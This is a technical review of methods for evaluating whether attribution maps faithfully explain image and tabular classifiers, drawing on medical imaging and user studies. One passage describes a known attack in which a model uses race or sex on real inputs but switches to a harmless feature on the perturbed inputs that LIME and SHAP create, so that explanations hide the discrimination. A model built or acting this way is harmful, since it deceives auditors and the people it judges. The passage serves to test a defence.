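Suppose an X-ray is divided into four patches, and a network predicts cancer with probability 0.9 for the whole image and 0.1 for an empty one. Map A ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, 4, and map B ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2.

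| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Map A wins both tests because it puts patch 1 first, and the network depends mostly on that patch.

Gevaert and colleagues consider three fillers for the removed pixels, each with a drawback. Using the dataset's average colour barely changes pixels that were already close to it. Random values add sharp noise, and blurring may leave the information in place.

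### When the damage itself changes the output

The output can fall because the network has lost information it needs, or merely because the altered image is out-of-distribution.

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested eleven attribution methods on two networks and two sets of photographs. In all four combinations, integrated gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, its deletion score was 0.065, against 0.139 for Grad-CAM (lower is better), and its insertion score was 0.154, against 0.563 (higher is better). This is probably because its highest-scoring pixels are scattered. Deleting them leaves small holes across the whole photograph, and inserting them produces scattered dots on a blank background. The network recognises neither image, which improves the deletion score but worsens the insertion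 score.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) provide figures that allow a rough estimate of the effect. They divided each photograph into 16 patches and deleted the one whose removal did the most harm. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. After further training on images with missing patches, it fell only from 76.9% to 54.0%. About a third of the original drop therefore disappeared once the network was familiar with missing patches, although the extra training may also have taught it to make better use of the other 15.

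Gevaert and colleagues limit the problem by removing at most 15% of the pixels. This keeps the images closer to real ones, but the test then provides little evidence about the rest of the map.

### Retraining, and masks that give away the label

In 2019, Hooker and others proposed a more thorough fix called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Researchers make an attribution map of every training and test image, remove the highest-scoring pixels from each image, and train a new network on the altered images (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*). Because the new network has been trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in its accuracy should reflect lost information. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, report that several attribution methods scored close to random rankings by this measure.

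Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR tests the data instead of the model, because the new network can use parts of the image that the old one ignored. Suppose every cancer X-ray shows both a mass and a timestamp, and the original network uses only the timestamp. A faithful map highlights the timestamp. When ROAR removes the timestamp, the new network learns to use the mass, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score.

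The removed region can also leak the label through its shape. Imagine a method that always highlights the top half of cat pictures and the bottom half of dog pictures. After removal, a new network can tell cats from dogs by where the grey area is. Its accuracy stays high even if every removed pixel was important. Hesse and colleagues express the condition for leakage using the mutual information between the class $C$ and the mask $M$,

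$$I(C; M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. If knowing the class makes the mask easier to predict, the mask carries information about the class.

Leakage can also come from the evidence a map leaves out. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a discharge summary that says the patient "denies chest pain". From the full text, the chance of readmission might be 55%. A map made for the class "readmitted" gives "denies" a low score because the word counts against that class. A test that keeps only the top-scoring words then drops "denies", and the chance appears to be 80%. They prove that when a method uses the true label to make its maps, the selected words can predict the label better than the full text does, even though they cannot contain more information than the full text. Using the predicted label instead prevents this on average,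 but individual maps can still make the prediction look more certain than it is.

Instead of retraining a network for each method, they train one substitute network on randomly masked inputs and use it to test every method. This takes much less compute, and because the masks are random, the network cannot learn to associate a mask's shape with a label. But if the substitute is trained on the true labels, the test still measures which features are informative, not which ones the original network relies on.

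ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and others proposed in 2022, avoids retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with an estimate from the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, so that the outline of the mask is hard to see. Its designers wanted attribution methods to rank the same whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first, which had not been the case with ROAR. Duan and colleagues tried ROAD on two networks, each trained on its own dataset, with both orders of removal. No two of the four resulting rankings were strongly correlated. They also point out that an estimated pixel still has a definite value, which is not guaranteed to have a neutral effect on the output.

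### Training the network to accept deletions

Hesse and colleagues instead adapt the network before the test. They continue its training on ImageNet with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. The position of the patch has nothing to do with the picture, so it cannot leak the label, and the same network can serve for all methods. They then delete each of the 16 patches in turn and compare the drops in output with the map:

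$$\text{score} = \text{rank correlation between } \sum_{i \in p} A_i \ \text{ and } \ f(x) - f(x \setminus p), \quad p = 1, \dots, 16$$

A score of 1 means the map ranks the patches in the same order as the deletions do, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The final score is the average over all test images.

The table compares this test with two that use the ordinary network and with an earlier test on computer-generated birds. Higher scores are better in every column, but the columns have different scales.

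| Method | Deletion curve, ordinary network | One patch at a time, ordinary network | One patch at a time, adapted network | Generated birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-noise reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| The same, signs removed | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 | 0.523 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
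| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Gradient | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.517 |

Grad-CAM's lead on the ordinary network disappears on the adapted one. The overall ranking of the methods changes less, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two patch tests. Even the best of these methods reaches only about 0.25, so its maps are a poor guide to which patch matters most.

Removing the signs improves integrated gradients' score on the deletion curve but worsens it on the other tests. Hesse and colleagues suggest that signs matter for small changes to the image and sizes matter for large ones. When they recalculated the map after every deletion, so that each map covered only a small change, the signed versions did best on the deletion curve too.

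The tests covered 23 methods in all, including two networks designed to produce their own maps. One of these, BagNet, scored 0.797. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small areas, so deleting a patch removes that patch's contribution and leaves most of the others unchanged. A map with one number per patch can therefore describe such a network well. However, this design is less accurate, at 68.4% compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50. Among the standard networks, scores fell as depth increased.

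The rankings barely changed with the random seed or the filler, so the test is repeatable. Its weakness is that, like occlusion with the logical OR, it treats two patches as unimportant if either is enough for the network. It also tests an adapted network instead of the original. The two networks' outputs were close (the probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between two different types of network), but adapting a network to missing patches could make it rely on more of the image.

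### Clean removal in computer-generated data

Removing features is easiest when researchers generate the images. FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, is a dataset of computer-generated cartoon birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The program that draws them can redraw a bird without its wings and fill in the background behind them. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is not out-of-distribution. The ground truth for a part's importance is the drop in the model's output when that part is removed.

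In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this design to black-and-white silhouettes, time series and tables. They turned each bird's outline into a time series by recording the distance from the bird's centre to each point on the outline, so removing a wing alters one stretch of the series. For the tables, they trained a network on three numerical features, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and "removed" a feature by lowering it one step. One of their measures is the overlap between the map $A$ and the ground truth $g$, $\sum_i \min(A_i, g_i)$. When $A$ and $g$ each add up to 1, a perfect match scores 1.

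| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

The gradient's near-perfect result for tables is almost built into the test. For a step this small,

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01 \times \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

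so the ground truth is the gradient, apart from a constant factor. Integrated gradients measure the change from zero up to the actual value, and a lower score for them shows only that this is a different quantity. Had the researchers removed features by setting them to zero, the ranking might well have been different.

The silhouette results also depend on the measure. LIME had the lowest overlap but the highest AUC for separating important pixels from random ones, 0.932 compared with 0.500 for the gradient. LIME scores whole segments of the image, so it can separate the bird from the background without getting the parts of the bird right.

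### Randomised weights and edge detectors

In 2018, Adebayo and others introduced a check that alters the network instead of the image. As Gevaert and colleagues describe it, the tester replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and makes the map again. This erases what the network learned, so the map should look very different. If it doesn't, the map does not depend on what the network learned and cannot reveal a shortcut. A related check compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. According to Jethani and colleagues, some gradient-based maps appear unaffected by either change.

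Failing is therefore serious, though some resemblance between the maps from before and after randomisation is legitimate. Even random filters tend to respond more strongly to the outline of a dog than to a plain wall. If only the last layers are random, the earlier ones still detect everything they detected before.

Passing the weight randomisation test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and printed the resulting noise as a map would pass perfectly, even though its maps would be worthless. It would pass because any change to the weights would produce a completely new map. The test can rule out methods that ignore the network, but it cannot show whether a method that responds to the network does so correctly.

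Attribution maps can also be compared with the output of an edge detector, which ignores the network. A method whose maps resemble that output is suspect, as with guided backpropagation in Yang and Kim's experiments, but the resemblance is not conclusive because a network may really rely on outlines. Scoring both maps against independent evidence, as Casper and colleagues did with hidden triggers, is more informative, though a method that scores higher than the edge detector may do so because of the shape of its maps.

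### Scores that disagree

There are so many faithfulness scores that a researcher can probably find one that favours their preferred method. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 attribution methods using 20 scores, about half of which are meant to measure faithfulness. For each method, they tested whether the faithfulness scores agreed on its rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, the scores did so in 44% of network-dataset combinations, averaged over the methods. The proportion was 0% for occlusion, 33% for integrated gradients and 100% for Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference inputs.

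These figures probably overstate the disagreement, because each statistical test used only about ten scores and could easily miss moderate agreement. Agreement would also be weak evidence, because most of the scores involve altering pixels, and a shared flaw could make them all rank the same method highest.

The ranking of methods by a single score can also change with the setting. Duan and colleagues ranked eight methods by deletion curves in 26 combinations of network, dataset and order of removal. Rankings were strongly correlated (above 0.8) in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, and in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first never gave strongly correlated rankings. Rankings hardly changed between different stages of training the same network, which suggests that the disagreements come mainly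 from real differences between the settings rather than from noise.

Duan and colleagues propose combining the rankings from all 26 cases, which puts gradient times input first and deconvolution last. They expect the side effects of removal to cancel out over many varied cases, but averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. In the patch test of Hesse and colleagues, gradient times input scored just 0.07, near the bottom of the table. A test on the network in question is more useful than a combined ranking to someone who has only one network to check.

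### High scores through a different route

Zhang and McMillan show that a map can get a high insertion score without describing how the network processed the original image. They wrote a program that searches directly for the pixel order with the best insertion curve. Its maps were fragmented and noisy, but on ImageNet with ResNet-50 they scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best of the eleven existing methods.

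To find out where the high score came from, they looked inside the network at its channels, each of which detects one kind of pattern. For each image, they switched off the channels that contributed most to the original prediction, one after another, until its probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off and calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

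Most existing methods lost more than half of their score on this network ($\rho$ between 0.38 and 0.46), while the optimised maps kept most of theirs ($\rho$ = 0.82). Switching off the same number of random channels left all the scores almost unchanged. The combinations of pixels in the optimised maps produced the right answer through channels the network had not needed for the original photograph, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. When they gave the program an all-black image, it still made networks of this type output a requested class in at least 92.8% of cases.

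This is convincing evidence that a high insertion score is not enough to validate an attribution map. The warning applies more to methods tuned to the score than to Grad-CAM or RISE, whose scores did depend on the original channels. The deletion test would also have raised suspicion, since the optimised maps did worse on it than all eleven existing methods on ResNet-50. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that the channel test has limits too. Switching off a channel may put the network into an unnatural state, much as adding a grey square makes an image unnatural. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that hid image patches did not distinguish the optimised maps from those of two respectable methods.

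### Breast scans with four kinds of removal

Poolpol and colleagues ran deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared seven attribution methods and four ways of removing a patch. Three replace the patch with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged but prevents the rest of the network from using the patch. The table gives the average confidence during deletion for a random order and for three of the methods. Lower values are better.

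| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were removed by blacking them out, no method was clearly better than removing patches at random. The same Grad-CAM maps were far better than random when patches were removed by attention masking, so a test using only black patches would have made all the maps look useless.

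Poolpol and colleagues blame the artificial intensities, which lay outside the range of the real scans. This can't be the whole explanation, because white was just as far outside the range and still separated the methods. They also say that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the kind of removal, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the top two methods swap places only by margins well within the statistical uncertainty. Attention masking is the most sensible of the four for a transformer, but masked inputs may also be unlike anything the network was trained on if it never had to work with patches missing.

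HiResCAM multiplies gradients and activations position by position, which avoids the averaging that makes Grad-CAM highlight disconnected images in hand-built tests. Although this fixes a proven fault, HiResCAM scored worse than Grad-CAM on this network. The heatmaps showed little sign of such differences. In one malignant example, all the maps for the malignant class highlighted the lesion, even though the methods' deletion scores differed substantially.

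### Scoring maps without removing anything

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid artificial inputs. Their test for tabular data, AXE, measures how well a map's highest-ranked features predict the model's output. For each input, it finds the rows of the dataset that are most similar on the top $n$ features alone, and takes a vote among the model's outputs for those rows. The score is how often the vote matches the model's output for the original input.

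In their example, a model outputs 1 if $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$. The data form four clusters, around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). If the map for the input (2, 2) ranks $x_1$ first, the nearest rows have $x_1$ close to 2 and the model outputs 1 for all of them, so the vote is right. If the map ranks $x_2$ first, the nearest rows come equally from the clusters at (2, 2) and (−2, 2), so the vote is no better than chance.

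Rawal and colleagues tested AXE against a known way of hiding discrimination. The attacker builds a model that uses race or sex to decide about real people but switches to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so the maps show the harmless feature. In all ten versions of this attack, AXE scored the correct explanation higher than the false one. Two scores based on altering the inputs did so in only half of their 20 comparisons. This is a good reason to look at a model's behaviour on real data.

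However, AXE measures how strongly features are associated with the model's output, not how much the model relies on them. In the earlier example of X-rays where a mass and a timestamp always occur together, a map that ranks the mass first and a map that ranks the timestamp first both get a perfect score, whichever feature the network uses. Conversely, a suppressor variable may be unrelated to the output on its own, in which case AXE gives a low score to a map that ranks it first, even if the model needs it.

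A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), recommends AXE for telling apart models that perform similarly but work differently. But AXE uses only a model's outputs on the dataset, so if two models agree on every row, any given map gets the same score for both. Telling them apart then requires an edited input on which their outputs differ.

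### Choosing a removal that fits the question

Every removal test depends on what replaces the missing feature, so the replacement should match the question. If the question is whether an X-ray network would give the same answer if the hospital stopped printing timestamps, the corner should be filled with the background that the timestamp covers. Swapping one hospital's timestamp for another's instead tests whether the network can distinguish them. Clinical X-rays will not have a grey square in the corner, so the network's response to one may not reflect how it behaves in a clinic.

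With a suitable replacement for the removed feature, a removal test gives direct evidence of whether the model relies on that feature, and a map that predicts the test's results is faithful in that respect. The test does not show whether the model should rely on the feature. A map that highlights the timestamp can get a perfect deletion score on a network that is unfit for use.

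## Comparison with human annotations, and tests with users

Many researchers judge attribution maps by how well they match human annotations, such as a radiologist's outline of the part of an X-ray that shows a disease, or the words a reader underlines as making a film review negative. This comparison can be done with any trained network, without planting features or altering images. But annotations record the evidence a person would use, which may differ from what the network uses.

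### Scoring a map against a marked region

The pointing game looks only at a map's highest-scoring pixel. If $M$ is the region an expert marked, the map scores a hit when

$$\arg\max_i A_i \in M$$

and the hit rate is the share of images with a hit. A random pixel hits with a probability equal to the region's share of the image. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, which scores maps of retina photographs, puts this chance level at 0.09% for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and 1.62% for four types of lesion combined. It also uses a lenient version that accepts any pixel within 15 pixels of a lesion. The typical box around a microaneurysm is only 2.5 pixels wide, so this tolerance enlarges the target from about 6 pixels to about 860. A lenient hit rate therefore needs its own, much higher chance level.

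Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two regions overlap. Researchers first turn the map into a region $B$ by keeping the pixels above some threshold, then compute

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}$$

Suppose a radiologist marks a mass of 40 × 40 pixels (1,600), the attribution map highlights a square of 60 × 60 (3,600), and the two regions share 1,200 pixels. Their union is 1,600 + 3,600 − 1,200 = 4,000 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 1,200 / 4,000 = 0.30. This score looks poor even though the map covers three quarters of the mass.

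The two scores can contradict each other. In one example from *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), a map of fluid around the lung has an IoU of only 0.078, but its highest-scoring pixel is a hit. In another, a radiologist's outline has an IoU of 0.682, but the point chosen as most representative is a miss.

Small targets also limit the IoU a map can reach. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) note in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that methods such as Grad-CAM give one value per cell of a network layer, so their maps cannot show anything finer than a cell. If a cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and a 10 × 10 lesion lies inside it, a map that highlights only that cell has an IoU of 100/1,024, or about 0.10.

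Even a perfect outline of an object may be the wrong reference for an attribution map, because the map may be meant to answer a different question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes why a network classifies a picture as a husky from why it chooses husky over shih-tzu. An outline of the whole dog might suit the first question, but the answer to the second may depend only on the fur, so a single annotation cannot be right for both.

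For text, the best-known benchmark of this kind is ERASER, which DeYoung and others published in 2020. It combines seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that justify each label. One of its scores is token F1. If $T$ is the set of tokens that the map selects and $R$ the set that people marked,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|T \cap R|}{|T| + |R|}$$

If people mark five words and the map selects four, including three of the marked words, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. ERASER also has a looser score, which counts a marked passage as found if its IoU with a passage the map selects is at least 0.5.

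DeYoung and others did not take agreement with people as proof of faithfulness, and added two removal tests:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the selected tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain. A good selection has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. A selection can match human annotations perfectly and still score badly on these measures. For example, if a network classifies reviews by the critic's name, a map that selects exactly the words people marked has a token F1 of 1 but a comprehensiveness of about 0.

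### Chest X-rays: a poor score for a nearly exact map

Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten findings in chest X-rays, including fluid, an enlarged heart, and support devices such as tubes. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how closely one expert matches another. For each combination of method and network type, the researchers averaged over 30 trained networks. They scored only images in which the finding was present and the networks had detected it, so that wrong diagnoses would not lower the maps' scores.

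Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average IoU was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, though Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two of the ten findings. The networks detected support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the network or the attribution method is responsible for such misses.

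A later network removes most of this uncertainty. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, divide each X-ray into 64 square patches, score every patch separately and average the results:

$$Z = \frac{1}{64} \sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

Patches cannot influence each other's scores, so $z_i$ is exactly patch $i$'s contribution to the output $Z$. On the ten findings, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one (AUC 0.907 versus 0.908). The table gives hit rates for four findings and the average over all ten, measured on the X-rays and outlines that Saporta and colleagues published.

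| Finding | Patch scores of MedicalPatchNet | Grad-CAM on an ordinary network | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.269 | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.372 | 0.308 | 0.718 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.794 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.668 | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Average of ten findings | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

The patch scores missed the marked region more than half the time, even though the method is almost exact. Wienholt and colleagues can smooth their maps by averaging over shifted copies of the image, which makes the maps slightly less exact, but this could hardly explain a gap of 0.33 between the network and the radiologist. Most of the gap must come from a difference between what the network uses and what radiologists mark. A benchmark that treated the radiologists' outlines as ground truth would count this difference as an error in the map.

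The enlarged heart shows how such a difference can arise even when the model uses no shortcut. Radiologists outline the whole heart, while maps typically highlight the edges that reveal its size, and both are reasonable. A program that always pointed to the heart's usual position in a frontal X-ray, without using any network, would probably score far more hits on this finding than either map in the table.

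The ranking of methods also depends on which images are included. When Wienholt and colleagues included wrong diagnoses, the best version of their patch maps had a higher average IoU than Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM (0.069 compared with 0.054). On correctly detected findings alone, Grad-CAM++ scored higher (0.238 compared with 0.168). Including the errors makes sense for a clinic, where people most need to understand wrong diagnoses. But a false alarm has no correct region, so the score then partly measures the network's accuracy.

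### Eye images: judging maps without outlines

Experts often have no time to outline regions in images, in which case researchers compare maps with known signs of disease by eye. Yavari, Schmoll and colleagues (2026) did this in *Applicability study of AI attribution methods for ophthalmic image classification* for two tasks, detecting diabetic damage in images of the blood vessels in the retina and detecting fluid in cross-sections of the retina. Their networks, based on the standard image classifier VGG16, were 94% and 98% accurate, respectively.

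They tested DeepLIFT and two newer methods. AGI adds up gradients along a path that leads the image towards a different class, so it needs no reference input. AttEXplore averages gradients over many slightly altered versions of the image. Neither dataset had pixel-level annotations, so the only numerical scores came from insertion and deletion tests on 50 images per dataset. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

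| Method | Fluid: insertion | Fluid: deletion | Blood vessels: insertion | Blood vessels: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.828 | 0.740 | 0.787 | 0.790 |
| AGI | 0.877 | 0.600 | 0.901 | 0.658 |
| AttEXplore | 0.868 | 0.640 | 0.938 | 0.680 |

DeepLIFT's insertion and deletion scores on the blood vessels, 0.787 and 0.790, are about what a random ranking of pixels would produce, although the insertion score looks respectable on its own. A random ranking should give the same average output whether the top-ranked pixels are added first or removed first, provided that both tests use the same filler. DeepLIFT's maps of a diseased and a healthy eye were also almost identical.

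AGI and AttEXplore had similar scores, though AGI did better on both tests for fluid. Yavari and colleagues still prefer AttEXplore for both tasks on grounds of plausibility, because it highlighted clinically meaningful structures more consistently. They found that maps with good insertion and deletion scores were not reliably clinically sensible, as one would expect if the networks sometimes use something a doctor would not. In one healthy eye, all three methods highlighted imaging artefacts, and Yavari and colleagues suggest that horizontal stripes in the maps may reflect a bias in the network. If so, a map that looks less clinically sensible could be more faithful to what the network uses. Removing the artefacts from the image and running the network again would help to test this.

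Annotation benchmarks are also of little use for evaluating maps of negative predictions. A healthy eye has no lesion to outline, and a network has to rule out disease across the whole image.

Outlines would have helped only as far as they were accurate. According to *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, an independent review of one public set of retina photographs increased the marked area of one type of lesion by about half and removed artefacts that annotators had labelled as bleeding. Even after correcting the outlines, experts agreed with each other with an $F_1$-score of only 0.90. If that score is computed over pixels, it corresponds to an IoU of 0.82, so small differences between methods near that level would mean little.

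### What a high or low overlap can support

Some researchers draw strong conclusions from very little overlap. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* calls the match between its Grad-CAM maps and known signs of cancer "compelling evidence" that the network has learned real disease patterns, but the maps' average IoU with the pathologists' outlines was 0.08. Grad-CAM's coarseness may explain the low score, as the paper suggests, but a score that low cannot be strong evidence that the network is sound.

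A high IoU would not have been enough either. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that detects fractures entirely from the letter on the X-ray, because every image with a fracture has an "R" and every other image has an "L". Attribution method A always highlights the letter, while method B highlights random pieces of bone and sometimes hits the fracture. Method B gets the better localisation score, although only method A shows what the network uses.

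A high overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the map is right or that the network uses the fracture. Unless someone has tested the network separately, each conclusion depends on assuming the other. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues accept that annotations are only a proxy for what a model uses, and also run deletion, insertion and weight randomisation tests. But their main result is better localisation, including a pointing-game score 71% higher than that of the strongest earlier method on brain scans.

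A low overlap can be more useful than a high one, because it may reveal a shortcut. In one X-ray, both of the networks that Wienholt and colleagues tested wrongly predicted a collapsed lung, and the maps highlighted a chest tube. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so a tube predicts the diagnosis in the training data. MedicalPatchNet's map shows each patch's actual contribution to the score, so it is good evidence that the patches containing the tube raised it. The Grad-CAM map for the ordinary network only suggests that the tube mattered, and someone would still have to check this by editing the image.

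Annotations can serve as evidence about an attribution method if two conditions hold. The first is that independent tests have shown the network to be robust, for example that replacing a nodule with healthy tissue changes its prediction while altering the rest of the scan does not. The second is that the marked region is the only plausible source of the information. Retinal fluid doesn't meet this condition, because the retina also thickens around it and a network could detect the thickening. A single small nodule in an otherwise normal lung comes closer to meeting it.

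When both conditions hold, a map that puts most of its attribution outside the outlined region is probably wrong. The annotations then save work, because researchers can run the edits on a sample of scans and use the outlines to score maps of thousands more. They should use the hit rate or the share of attribution inside the region rather than the IoU, because the network may need only part of the nodule.

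### People who like a map, and people who predict the model better

Researchers can test how people use the maps instead of comparing the maps with people's outlines. The outcomes of these tests differ greatly in what they show.

It is easiest to measure whether people like a map. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 maps came from correctly classified images, and the clinicians did not compare them with maps of a network known to be faulty, so the rating cannot show whether they would have noticed a fault. They also found that 9% of the maps visibly highlighted artefacts, which is more informative because it identifies images that someone could edit and test.

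More accurate diagnosis is a more valuable outcome, but it also does not test whether people understand the model. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans without Grad-CAM maps and then read them again with the maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors each to about one, and they needed about a quarter less time. Some of this improvement may come from seeing the same scans twice. Having half the readers start with the maps would have separated the two effects. Even if the maps did cause an improvement, that would show only that they directed attention to tumours. A radiologist could benefit from that without learning anything about when the network fails.

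Researchers can also test whether maps help people predict the model's output on new inputs. *Pando* measured this with a language model in place of human users. In 2020, Alqaraawi and others tested people, using LRP maps of an image classifier. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, the maps helped participants understand the model better but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. Someone who knows that a network responds to a dog's ears still doesn't know how it will weigh the ears against everything else in a new photograph.

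### People who catch a faulty model

People look for shortcuts in attribution maps mainly to catch faulty models, so user studies should also test whether they catch them. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two ways to test this, both of which Ribeiro and others used in 2016. In one, people see the predictions of a model with a known fault, either with or without explanations, and say what is wrong with the model and whether they would trust it. In the other, they see explanations of two models that perform similarly, only one of which has a fault, and choose the model they prefer.

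Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, a model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend that model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three of the models.

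| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, but overwhelmingly because of its predictions rather than its maps. Predictions may not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, since they can be correct on every image the tester sees. Most participants said that the maps for the model that relied on the background highlighted something unexpected. Some of them still recommended it, so noticing an odd map evidently does not always lead people to decide that a model is unfit for use.

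Every participant in this experiment saw maps, so it cannot show how people would have rated the models without them. Adebayo and colleagues added that comparison in their 2022 study of unknown shortcuts, which had 200 participants. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The task was again to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of the following:

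- SmoothGrad maps
- scores for how strongly the model responds to concepts that people have defined, such as a tag (a method called TCAV)
- the training images with the most influence on a prediction
- predictions without any explanation

The table gives the median ratings. A useful explanation should lower the rating of the faulty model, which relied on a shortcut, but not the rating of the sound model.

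| What participants saw | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective when people did not know about the shortcut, because no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores gave that model a median rating below the midpoint.

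This conclusion is fair if an explanation has to stop people from using a faulty model. But the ratings also show that attribution maps helped modestly. People who saw only predictions and had no warning rated both models at 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. With the maps, people were undecided about the faulty model instead of recommending it, and this difference from the predictions-only group was statistically significant. Influential training images did worse, since people who saw them gave both models the same rating.

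Telling people about possible shortcuts did not change the median ratings with SmoothGrad, even though they then knew what to look for. This may be partly because SmoothGrad's maps highlight a planted tag whether or not the model relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of images with such a tag to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For SmoothGrad on dog breeds, the average was 0.76 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 for models that did not.

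A more faithful map might still not be enough to help users find a model's errors. In a 2018 experiment that Adebayo and colleagues describe, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others gave people a linear model of house prices and its coefficients. People struggled to find the model's mistakes, even though the coefficients left no room for attribution error.

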